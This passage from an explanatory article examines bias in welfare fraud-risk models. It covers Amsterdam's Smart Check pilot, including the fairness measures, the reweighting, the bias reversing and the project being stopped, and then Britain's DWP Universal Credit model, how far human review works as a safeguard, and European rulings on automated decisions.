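| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the last measure too focused on the model's efficiency.

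That choice was reasonable, but it permits more inequality than it seems to. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating, so 53% and 40% needed no investigation. If the city wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would meet its standard exactly. But an applicant who needed no investigation would have a 28% chance of being wrongly flagged if Dutch (15/53) and a 37% chance if not (15/40). The 47% and 60% come from human judgements, so nobody knows how much of the difference between them is real.

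The gap was larger for nationality of origin than for citizenship. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The model had no access to nationality, so it must have picked up the difference through other features. Van Schie and colleagues' proposal is limited here because Amsterdam's list of features looked fairly harmless.

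### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and the label "investigation-worthy". Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city had corrected only for nationality, and other gaps remained. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and the difference grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing one characteristic could leave the model unfair to people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background.

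Between April and August 2023, Smart Check scored 1,582 real applications and flagged 408 of them. The city told applicants about the model and let them opt out, but nobody did. The pattern of bias was now nearly the reverse of the first model's.

| Process | Wrongful flags by nationality | Wrongful flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More for Dutch applicants | More for women |
| First model | 30% more likely for non-Dutch applicants | 14% more likely for men |
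| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men still worse off |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | More for Dutch applicants | 22% more likely for women |

Nobody has established why. The reweighting may have overcorrected on new applicants, or the staff who judged the flags in the pilot may have applied different standards from the experts who judged the test cases. The second explanation is plausible because the pilot's results resemble the caseworkers' pattern.

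Part of the reversal could also be chance. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% difference would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. If the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Even if three quarters of the flags were wrong, the difference would be within the usual margin of error. The city's evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive, which seems fair.

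People also disagree about whether the model worked. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one. Their account is easier to check because they published the data behind it. However, they relied on totals from the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own results. They believe the model flagged too many applications because its cut-off was too low, which the city could easily have changed, but the change in the bias would have been harder to fix.

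### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He said he would have found it hard to justify a model that contained "enormous bias". The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Some of those involved thought it was too early to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for about another year. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, points out that nobody can rule out bias, and that the city should have asked how much was acceptable and how to reduce it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, noted that stopping was also a decision, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to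 a higher standard than humans.

Their point about the caseworkers is strong. Amsterdam measured bias in its human process only because it was building a model, and it did not then correct that bias. The city promised a report on the subject but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that the city might have been wrong to start with such a complicated system, and that it would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, thought the technical protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

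The welfare clients' representatives had objected to the system's purpose as well as its errors. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process also discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to address living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. It would also need testing for bias, but a mistaken flag would lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

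The *Researchworthiness* entry in Amsterdam's public Algorithm Register was last changed in September 2025 and lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the city's pre-pilot claims that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better at choosing whom to investigate.

### Britain's Universal Credit model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has kept using its model despite finding disparities. The model flags possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people on low incomes, and the advances are loans to new claimants waiting for their first payment.

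The department carried out a fairness analysis in February 2024 and later that year released a redacted version to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information law. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality, meaning that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others.

DWP did not disclose which groups fared worse or by how much, arguing that fraudsters could exploit the details. The finding is therefore hard to interpret, because the gaps could be trivial or serious. The department could have published the size of each gap without revealing which features the model used.

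DWP had not analysed race, sex, religion, sexual orientation, pregnancy or gender reassignment. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, had noted in 2023 that DWP's ability to test for unfair effects was limited, partly because claimants don't always answer its optional questions about equality.

DWP considered it reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model. Its main defence was that a member of staff always makes the final decision, so the model cannot refuse anyone a payment by itself.

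### Human review as a safeguard

DWP's defence is partly right, because a careful official can clear someone whom a model has wrongly flagged, and this prevents the most serious harm. But the official reviews the case after the model has flagged it, so the person still faces questions, delays and perhaps a home visit. For a new claimant who needs an advance to buy food, a delay may matter nearly as much as a refusal.

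Another DWP model, for housing benefit, shows how large this burden can be. According to figures released to the campaign group Big Brother Watch in 2024, about two thirds of the claims it flagged as high risk over three years were legitimate. More than 200,000 people had to go through a human review before being cleared.

Reviewers also find it hard to notice bias in which claims the model selects. An official who sees only flagged claims can judge whether each one contains an error, but not whether the model flags too many disabled people or overlooks similar errors by others. The hospital doctors who reviewed scores from Optum's software had the same difficulty, and barely changed the share of Black patients who joined the care programme.

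A high score can influence how staff review a claim. In the Dutch childcare case, staff knew that the model had rated a claim as risky but not why. Some told PwC that they requested documents as instructed and may have searched extra carefully for problems that would confirm the score. This is a recollection, and nobody measured the effect. If it is accurate, the review did not correct the model's bias and may have produced evidence that seemed to support it.

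Amsterdam tried to prevent this by training its staff and giving them a checklist of six questions, such as whether the three most influential pieces of data gave a clear sign that something was wrong. A different department made the final decision on the benefit. The published results compare the model's flags between groups, but they don't show whether the checklist made the reviewers fairer.

An office could test whether a high-risk label affects how its reviewers search for errors. It could mix some randomly chosen claims with the flagged ones, without telling reviewers which were which, and label a random half of the claims as high risk. If reviewers found more errors in the labeled half, the label would be affecting their search, since the two halves would otherwise be alike. The office would need to protect claimants from the consequences of any false findings.

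European law gives human review less weight than DWP does. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa, a German credit bureau that supplies scores to banks. Bank staff made the lending decisions, but they nearly always refused applicants with a low score, so the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. Data protection law prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. How staff behave in practice therefore matters, as well as whether they have the formal power to disagree.

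The ruling alarmed the Dutch government. Its lawyers advised in March 2024 that even choosing someone for an extra tax check was probably an automated decision, which would have made much of the state's risk profiling unlawful. In October the Data Protection Authority took a more lenient view, saying public bodies could use risk profiling without special legislation if they checked for discrimination beforehand and regularly afterwards, told people about the profiling, and ensured it had no significant consequences without meaningful human involvement. The government accepted this advice, but Çapkurt questions whether it complies with European law.

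By that standard, Çapkurt thinks Smart Check was probably lawful under the rules on automated decisions, because staff had real discretion. We can't tell whether the childcare model was, because the tax authority's records don't show how officials used the scores. Meaningful human involvement is also a test under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so DWP may need similar evidence about its own staff.

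Safeguards of this kind may do little to reassure claimants. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who depended on benefits were the most sceptical of automated welfare decisions. The prospect of a right of appeal increased their trust only slightly. The researchers recommend involving claimants in the design of such systems. Amsterdam did so, but went ahead with its system even though the claimants asked the city not to build it.
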